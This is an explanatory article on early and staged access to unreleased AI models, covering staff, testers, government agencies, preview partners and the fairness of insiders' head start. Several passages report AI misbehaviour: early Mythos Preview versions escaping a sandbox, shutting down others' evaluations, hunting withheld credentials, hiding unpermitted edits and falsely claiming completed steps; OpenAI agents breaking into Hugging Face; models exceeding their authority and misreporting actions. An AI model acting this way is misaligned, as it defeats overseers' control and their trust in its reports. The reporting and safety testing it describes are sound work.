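# Early access to unreleased AI models for company insiders, executives and selected developers

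## Who uses a new AI model before the public does

Early access to an AI model is any use of it by selected people or organizations before ordinary customers can use it. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and open them to users in stages. The team that trains a model uses it first, followed by other staff and the company's executives, then outside testers and government agencies, then a few chosen customers. Sometimes the developer adds a limited preview, a publicly announced stage in which only approved organizations may use the model. The last stage, which some models never reach, is general release, when any ordinary customer can use the model.

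This widening of access is usually called staged release. The order is typical but can vary, and the stages overlap. For example, a government team may keep testing a system after the public has it.

### Inside the company

A model is usable well before its training ends. Developers save snapshots, called checkpoints, during training, and the training team tests them to track the model's progress. Some versions have no safeguards. Anthropic mentions a "helpful only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release generally. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and risks.) Companies keep such versions for research because an unrestricted model is more useful there, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

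The developer's wider staff get the model next. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets the model. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits it to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the model's task instead, arguing that the narrower definition leaves out publicly available models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data for their successors.

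In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI added a check before employees could use a new model. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Mythos for signs that it might damage the company's systems before opening it to staff. This was the company's first such review. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a "blocking" evaluation of the model's alignment (whether it does what its makers intend), which had to come before any internal use.

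Internal use calls for caution because an internal model may be able to run code on the company's servers and change its live systems, while outside customers reach a model through an interface that logs and limits what it can do. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal models and the people who use them often also have access to the training infrastructure, the safety tests and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy.

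Staff typically have access to a model for weeks or months before its release. Using it speeds up their work and helps the company understand the model. Stix and colleagues expect developers to discover many of a model's abilities, good and bad, simply by using it. Anthropic collects employees' impressions of a model's strengths and weaknesses as evidence for its risk assessments, but calls these self-reports "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

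Information about unreleased models stays fairly secret at this stage. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that safety researchers at AI companies usually share only what their employers would approve of, while other researchers occasionally let slip what looks like an important trade secret. Companies also hide some projects from their own staff, so an engineer knows less than the chief executive. Developers have no standard way of reporting who has access to an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues want them to publish at least the approximate number of employees with access and their seniority.

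### Contracted testers and government agencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access outside testers get and the agreements they sign. Testers receive early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own results. Those who study hacking or biological risks get the model both with and without its safeguards, because refusals would hide what it can do. Some may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may help them catch it underperforming on purpose. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors of o3, a 2025 model, worked first on early checkpoints and then on the final launch candidates.

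Early access can last only a few weeks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in 2025.

Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI treat the unreleased model, its outputs and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Testers may publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it reviews the research for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt on publications does not limit its grounds for refusal to those two. Another excerpt exempts results obtained from the publicly released version. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of their findings, though some decline. It wants their second opinion to guard against what it calls "self-confirmation". Before release, testing under these terms only loosely fits the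 strict definition of independent evaluation, which is testing by a body that did not build the model and can report findings the developer dislikes.

Governments also test unreleased models, mainly through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser. OpenAI reports that the CAISI team used that access to learn how the system fitted together, and later attacked the released version to find security holes. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given both agencies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. The agencies found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

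Safety researchers could also apply to try OpenAI's next models through *Early access for safety testing*, a programme it announced in late 2024. Most outside testing still took place just before launch. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would give outside groups access during training, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that it had not named a partner or set terms of access. Anthropic had named such a partner the week before, the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years.

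### Chosen customers, previews and general release

Customers usually get early access for a matter of days. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four firms that tried Claude Opus 4.6 early: Harvey, which makes software for lawyers; Shopify, an online-shop company; and bolt.new and Lovable, which offer app-building services. They received a pre-production model and tested it on their hardest problems. Harvey had experienced lawyers try it on legal tasks while the firm ran its own benchmark. The bolt.new team kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid biasing one another.

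Anthropic wanted frank reports of where the model failed, which it says shape the version it releases. The firms wanted their own products ready on launch day. Anthropic does not give the confidentiality terms in this account. AI companies also get endorsements from early access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page includes praise from Harvey, the trading firm Jane Street and the coding company Cognition. Staff at all three had evidently tried the model before launch.

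If a model looks dangerous, its developer may give access only to trusted partners approved by the company or a government. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, OpenAI did this in June 2026, when it gave about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol with the US government's approval.

An AI model can reach different groups on different dates and in different versions, so a release date means little unless it specifies the version and the group. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses went first so that they could deal with their vulnerabilities. Subscribers to the paid ChatGPT plans and developers who build on OpenAI's models were to follow within days. In companies on the enterprise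 plan, the model stayed off until an administrator enabled it. The launch version refused advanced security work, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and OpenAI planned looser safeguards for security defenders some weeks later. Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations, named Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Work that a model does before release

An unreleased model can affect people who have never heard of it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing models that nobody outside the companies could buy. The companies told the US government promptly, but the public did not hear about the weaknesses until the December announcement.

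Developers also routinely use internal models to write code, generate training data and do research on the next model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison its successors' training data. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because they may not know the model exists.

Regulators get a little more information than the public about how companies use their models internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of frontier models to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues point out that these laws leave companies wide discretion over what to include.

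Some models may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats permanent internal use as a standard case, alongside temporary internal use. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has announced superintelligence as its only product, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then internal. In the small sample of 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant argued that a company does better to sell a smaller model derived from the big one, because rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers. Safety now gives companies another motive to keep models internal. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article that drew on more than two dozen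 sources, that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release.

### How long developers have waited

In one of the best-known delayed releases, OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. It released a small version in February, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version as it appeared. "Staged release" then meant delaying the stronger versions for everyone, whereas developers today more often limit who can use a new model at first.

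By 2022, developers were keeping finished models private. An Anthropic employee later said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. For other models, the time between completion and release can be roughly estimated from the available records.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Gap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, speech) | Model complete, late 2022 | Public debut, early 2024 | Over a year | Stix and colleagues |
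| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, the long first phase of training | Release, 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | Earliest known date of its forerunner, "Q*", November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| GPT-5 | METR receives the model | Release, 2025 | 3 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff receive an early version, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |

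These periods are measured between different points, so the apparent fall from months to weeks may be misleading. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration for GPT-4, but counting from the end of pretraining gives seven. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 are only a minimum, since OpenAI's staff may have had the model for much longer. The six weeks for Mythos ended with an announcement and a restricted preview, not general release.

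Competition has plausibly shortened the wait between a model being ready and its public release. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months, and they guess that insiders' overall lead in information is about two and a half months. They also think the trend could reverse, because a company whose models sped up its own research might get far enough ahead to feel little pressure to release anything.

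People disagree about who should have a model during this private period. Some would leave the choice to the company that built it, because it knows the model best and can match access to the risks. Others want the private period to be as short as possible, so that insiders don't get a long head start. A third group wants independent evaluators to examine the model before customers get it, and to have the right to publish what they find. Still others want governments to decide who may use the most powerful models first. Much of the dispute depends on how accurately staff, software developers and executives judge the models they use, and on what outside evaluators find that insiders miss.

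## The case for letting developers choose the first users

The developers' case is mostly practical. A small first group can find a model's faults while the developer can still retrain it. If the model could help attackers, the developer can give it to defenders first so they have time to prepare. Until the model is released, the developer can also still decide to withhold it. It can make these choices quickly because it runs the tests and sees the results before anyone else.

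Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 is a good test of these claims because the company published a detailed account of it, including the mistakes it made.

### The review before staff could use Mythos Preview

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. The gains it saw while training Mythos made that look risky, because staff let AI agents work inside the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore let only a small testing group use the first usable version for 24 hours, and kept it out of agent tools such as Claude Code, its coding product, during that period.

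Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of colleagues' real coding requests to see what the model would do. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Other tests checked whether it was hiding dangerous abilities by underperforming, and how it behaved when researchers suppressed internal signs that it knew it was being tested. The teams combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

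The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious hidden instruction instead of following it. The reviewers found no sign that it was pursuing coherent goals of its own, but they caught it claiming to have completed steps it had skipped and submitting proofs it knew were wrong. It was also better than its predecessor at doing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing. The reviewers recommended going ahead, and staff got the model on 24 February.

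The worst faults appeared only after that. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Early versions also searched computer memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In one case the model edited files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's history.

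Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and adjusted its training several times in response. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

This supports the claim that early use exposes faults in time to fix them, but it also shows weaknesses in the review that came first. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff, and some outside pilot users had early versions too. The company later concluded that the 24-hour review had not tested the model hard enough in long sessions of independent work, its main worry. The worst behaviour is rare, so testers need a great many long sessions to see it, and Anthropic's automated testing tool has trouble simulating them convincingly. The deadline also encouraged the team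 to look for the most blatant failures.

A small group also could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model. Keeping the first group small limits the damage a faulty model can do, but a small group also finds fewer of the model's faults. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with trial runs beforehand and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

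### Why defenders got the model first

Anthropic's tests also showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's own developers) in major operating systems and web browsers. That ability can help a company secure its software or help a criminal break into it. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, but would let selected organizations use it for defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

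Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict access did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. This counts in developers' favour, because Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required. But the reliability of a restriction left to a company's discretion depends on the people in charge, and another company might have sold the same model to everyone.

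The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) are the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

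Anthropic wanted to give defenders "a head start", and they had a lot to fix. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have used the flaw to crash it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers of both programs fixed the flaws before Anthropic described them.

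By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and getting them fixed.

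A head start is useful only if the fixes arrive before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI apparently had one sooner. In August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By OpenAI's definition, such a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme were the first to get the model, released as GPT-6 Astra, in September. The company kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

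In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. The company still decides who qualifies, but security teams no longer have to wait for an invitation.

### One version for the public and one for trusted partners

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need very robust safeguards against misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. It had a partial way around this problem by 9 June, the date of its joint *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

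Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use, while Mythos went first to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next generation, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes extra safeguards that stop Fable from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. The company has since made Fable and Mythos versions of its 5.2 model.

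The split addresses one of the main complaints about restricted previews, that they deny the public a useful model because of a few dangerous abilities. With Fable, a lawyer or a programmer can use most of what the model can do. But the safeguards sometimes get in the way. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes Anthropic's warning that they are imperfect and could hinder legitimate work. Security researchers with no connection to a trusted partner lose the most, since Fable may block the very tasks they need.

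The extra safeguards are also aimed at misuse by people, so they do little about reckless behaviour by the model itself. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to the earlier Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5 because the two share an underlying model. If internal testing had missed a fault in that model, the fault would have reached both the public and the trusted partners.

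Anthropic did not have the last word on access to either version, because the US government later ordered it to suspend both.

### A few days with Claude Opus 4.6

Most early access has little to do with dangerous abilities. Harvey, Shopify, bolt.new and Lovable tried Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 because they build products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic does not say how many days they had it.

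The firms tested Opus 4.6 on work that mattered to them. Harvey ran it on BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark of legal work, and it scored 90.2%, with full marks on 40% of the tasks. A developer at bolt.new gave it a chart bug that the previous model had failed to fix at least five times. On its first try, Opus 4.6 traced the bug to eight database searches running at once and other requests bypassing the limit on how many the program could send. An engineer at Shopify had it translate a large code library from one programming language to another. Lovable's engineering lead, Alexandre Pesant, tried it on a subway-mapping project that earlier models had failed to complete, and it got further than they had.

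It is harder to tell what changed as a result. Anthropic says some of the feedback was critical, but the only specific results it describes are favourable, and it names no faults that the firms found or changes that it made in response. Ben Lafferty, the Shopify engineer, said this was one of the first early tests that had produced no substantial feedback to pass on. A few days would leave little time for retraining anyway.

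A company is unlikely to list complaints in a blog post written just after a launch, so the programme may have caught more problems than Anthropic mentions. The benefit to the four firms is clearer, since they had time to prepare their products.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI provided better evidence that a developer will act on bad results. In late September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October. In tests, the model had gone beyond users' instructions and failed to describe its actions accurately, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), which drew on reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post.

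Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on its predecessor in "model laziness". But Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authority and how it reported its actions. These faults are particularly serious in an agent, because someone who hands over a long task may not watch each step and so depends on the agent's own account of what it did.

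The decision probably had a commercial cost. The Milwaukee Sun noted in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that it came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has launched products before. A company that treated safety testing as a formality would presumably have released the model anyway.

OpenAI had also held back the previous model. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved its isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. In early August it also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. So a developer can intervene well before launch, when outsiders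 may not know there is anything to stop.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but described the bar for shipping to users as "extremely high". This suggests that a model can fail the standard for customers and still be acceptable for some internal use. If so, cancelling a release protects ChatGPT users from a model's faults but may leave the company's own systems exposed to them.

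### When developers judge their own tests

In all these cases the developer picked the testers, set the terms and decided what the results meant. Each of these powers can bias the outcome, even if everyone is honest.

Anthropic could hardly have left Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple out of Project Glasswing, since so much of the world's software depends on them. But these firms had also supported Anthropic in its legal fight with the US Department of Defense, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and ITPro suggested that the partnership could give Anthropic more leverage over the government. Three of the firms also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. This does not show that Anthropic chose its partners for the wrong reasons, but it does mean that the first users were not disinterested judges. A firm that hopes to be invited to the next test also has some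 reason not to criticize this one.

Developers can also disagree about how much caution is enough. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to go public. Perhaps both were right, since they had different models and safeguards. But each company was judging the safety of its own work, and a lot of money depended on its decision.

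The cancelled release is also weak evidence about how reliable internal testing is. It shows that OpenAI caught serious faults once and acted on them, which could happen at a company that catches nine serious faults in ten or at one that catches only one in ten. Measuring how often testing fails would require counting the faults it missed, including those that nobody has found yet.

OpenAI measured one fault in GPT-5.6 Sol only after customers were already using the model. The Hugging Face break-in had shown the need for a new test, so OpenAI built one to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, as OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. That figure is for the model without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower.

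On the same test, GPT-6 Astra overstepped in 0% of cases. Within a month, OpenAI was cancelling Astra's successor, partly because it exceeded its authority. The two results may come from different tests, but they are a reason not to assume that a fault fixed in one version will stay fixed in the next.

Developers can reasonably reply that much of the evidence against their testing comes from them. Anthropic chose to publish the incidents that its 24-hour review had missed and explained why, and OpenAI published the 48% figure. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organizations, and used their results in its risk assessment. Speed also matters when other companies are a few months behind. By choosing its own partners, Anthropic had outside organizations looking for flaws within weeks of giving the model to its staff. A slower process might have used up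 much of the time defenders had.

A company that publishes some of its mistakes may not have published all of them, and Anthropic does not claim to have found every problem. In the Mythos Preview system card, it reports discovering oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model. The system card also calls it "alarming" that the industry is heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger ways of ensuring safety. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this one.

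## The case against a privileged head start

Even a developer that judged its own models perfectly would give an advantage to the people it let in first. For a few days or months, they have a tool that their competitors cannot buy, usually because the developer picked them. This advantage is the main argument for keeping private periods as short as possible.

People with early access can do more work, and they learn what is coming before others do. Those with an audience can also shape the public's first opinion of the model. A shorter private period would reduce some of these advantages more than others.

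### Doing more work

In July 2026, Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview, a model most of their peers could not get. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Cryptographers often study such versions. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attacks are substantial research advances, although neither affects any system in use.

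Credit in research tends to go to whoever publishes first, so a university cryptographer without the model was at a disadvantage unrelated to ability. The size of that disadvantage is hard to judge because Anthropic also has skilled researchers and plenty of computing power.

The length of the head start depends a lot on who gets it. Harvey, which makes legal software, tried Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch but probably gained only days on its rivals. The partners in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for more than two months before Anthropic offered the public a comparable model.

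The developer's own staff usually have the longest head start, and they can use the unreleased model to build the next one. Shortening the private period would help less in their case, because someone has to test a model before its release, and the people who test it can also use it for other work.

### Knowing what is coming

Insiders also gain information. In the 2026 Redwood Research post written with Anders, Buck tried to estimate the value of this information by comparing two ways of learning more about AI. One is a crystal ball that shows everything Buck would otherwise know *n* months from now. The other is a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that normally comes with it. Buck thinks the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were about 2.5.

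The estimate covers three kinds of information. Buck thinks the most important is knowledge of safety work. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains models to behave well, what tends to go wrong and how the company deals with it. For example, companies have published very little about their character training, which shapes a model's personality. It would also be useful to know how people inside a company react to evidence of misalignment, and whether they are likely to make good decisions under pressure.

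Insiders' knowledge of what new models can do does not stay private for long, because companies now tend to release models soon after testing them. Insiders can also be wrong about what matters. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and many employees of American AI companies did not expect the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 to be so good.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. Knowing them would have helped outsiders predict AI progress, but Buck thinks few such technical secrets matter for safety. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the private ones, and they reveal a lot about how developers train AI.

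Buck expects competition to shrink the insiders' lead at first, but the lead could grow again if one company's models sped up its research enough to put it well ahead. A two-month lead would also matter more then, because more would happen in that time, and the public might learn of important decisions only after they had become irreversible.

This is the judgement of one researcher, Buck, who is not very sure of it. The company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but Buck would like a proper survey. Buck also hears a lot of industry gossip and often talks to people at AI companies, so a typical outsider is probably further behind.

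Buck's estimate also leaves out two things that matter for the economic argument: the benefit of using the newest models, and the value of information that doesn't help make AI go well. An investor or a rival company would value information differently. A training method with no bearing on safety could save a competitor millions of dollars, and a launch date could be worth money to a gambler.

OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff that the person had used confidential company information in connection with these markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the original report in WIRED. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

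There may have been other cases. The financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions on OpenAI-related events since 2023, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. They included $309,486 in bets from 13 new accounts before OpenAI launched its web browser. That looks suspicious, but it does not prove that the bettors had inside information. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with such information, on the theory that their bets are a useful signal.

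### The encryption findings of December 2026

Much more money was at stake with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found while testing unreleased models. The US government heard about them first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) hinted at them publicly by urging faster upgrades to encryption and citing private disclosures by AI companies. Some other businesses knew more than the public. The next day Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and added that the details could not come out yet, in a post quoted in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

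Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the findings were theirs. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, the methods they used or the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the head start lasted.

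The uncertainty was a particular problem for bitcoin owners. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that an owner has authorized a payment, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it. The newsletter complains that such knowledge is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult.

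Bitcoin fell almost 14% on 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning, before recovering some of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Early on 5 December it reached a low of $40,907, about a third below its high four days earlier. The companies released their statement later that day. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then fell back.

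Bitcoin's fall had other causes besides the encryption warnings. *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the price had been falling since thieves breached the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. Inquisitr's figures imply that roughly half of the fall since early November came before the NSA's warning. On 4 December, a false rumour also spread that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve any problem a quantum computer can. Bitcoin kept falling after OpenAI denied the rumour.

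Official messages added to the confusion. The NSA described a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, but on the same day it joined two other government bodies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

There is no public evidence that anyone traded on the findings. But anyone who knew which algorithms were affected knew more about bitcoin's safety than most people trading it. They could have profited from rising prices as well as falling ones. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply, and Zcash, a cryptocurrency whose developers say they are working on protection against quantum computers, gained about 30% in a day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026).

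The episode also shows a limit of Buck's crystal ball, since insiders know some things that the public may not learn for years. In late September, an outsider who could see 2.5 months ahead would have known about the December statement, but still not which algorithms were weak.

All this makes early access look unfair, but it is not a good reason to release models sooner. If the companies had released these models immediately, anyone could have used them to look for the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act.

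A better remedy might be to record who knows about such a finding and bar those people from trading until it is public. OpenAI already forbids its employees from using confidential information for personal gain. But that policy does not bind the officials and outside executives whom the company briefs, so they would need their own rules.

### Reviews by invited testers

A developer that chooses its early testers can also influence a model's first reviews without asking for praise. A reviewer with early access can publish on launch day, when interest is highest and everyone else is just starting to try the model. Reviewers who criticize the model harshly may worry about not being invited next time. The developer can also invite people who already like its products, and a non-disclosure agreement keeps all the testers quiet until launch.

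OpenAI's preview of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 is a well-documented example. The company invited Willison, a software developer and blogger, to its headquarters with four other developers, Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang. They spent a couple of hours trying the new models while a professional crew filmed them. Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a waiver allowing OpenAI to use the video, and he disclosed that the time was paid. OpenAI then put the edited video on YouTube, so the testers also appeared in its publicity.

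Some of the resulting praise was extravagant. Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, a launch-day review based on testing by Hylak and Wang, called the model "the closest to AGI we've ever been". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) But early access evidently does not make every tester exaggerate. After two weeks with GPT-5, Willison described it as a new favourite that rarely made mistakes but was "not a dramatic departure" from earlier models.

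The public was less impressed in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025). Browne, who makes YouTube videos about AI and programming, had loved the model, and viewers accused him of being a shill. He responded with a video that Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* describes as an apology that wasn't really one. Browne said the GPT-5 on sale differed from the one he had tested.

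Birchtree's blogger accepts that Browne was sincere but suspects that taking part in the launch made him more enthusiastic. The blogger admits feeling the same effect when recording a podcast at a conference instead of on an ordinary call. On this view, reviewers can be biased even if they aren't thinking about their next invitation. The blogger also thinks nobody should give a confident verdict on a model after a day or so of use, which would rule out many launch-day reviews, whether or not the reviewer was invited.

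Browne's explanation is plausible too. GPT-5 was a group of models with a router that chose which one should answer each request. The router failed at launch, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi complains that it was often unclear which version people were reacting to, and that the router and the usage limits changed rapidly after release. Invited testers and the public may have disagreed because they were using different products.

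Browne's own explanation is a reason to distrust early reviews, because an honest review can mislead customers if the released model differs from the one that reviewers tried. His case therefore does not show that early access made him too generous, and one case could not show how common that problem is.

### What attackers would gain

Releasing a model to everyone at once also gives it to criminals and hostile governments. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of the signatories sell AI or security services, so they may gain from the warning. But Glasswing's partners had already found thousands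 of serious flaws with Mythos Preview, and attackers with the same model could presumably have found many of them.

This is a good reason to delay access to hacking abilities, but not to give one maker of legal software a model before another. AI developers need some customers to try a model early and report its faults, but they could choose those customers by lottery from the firms that apply.

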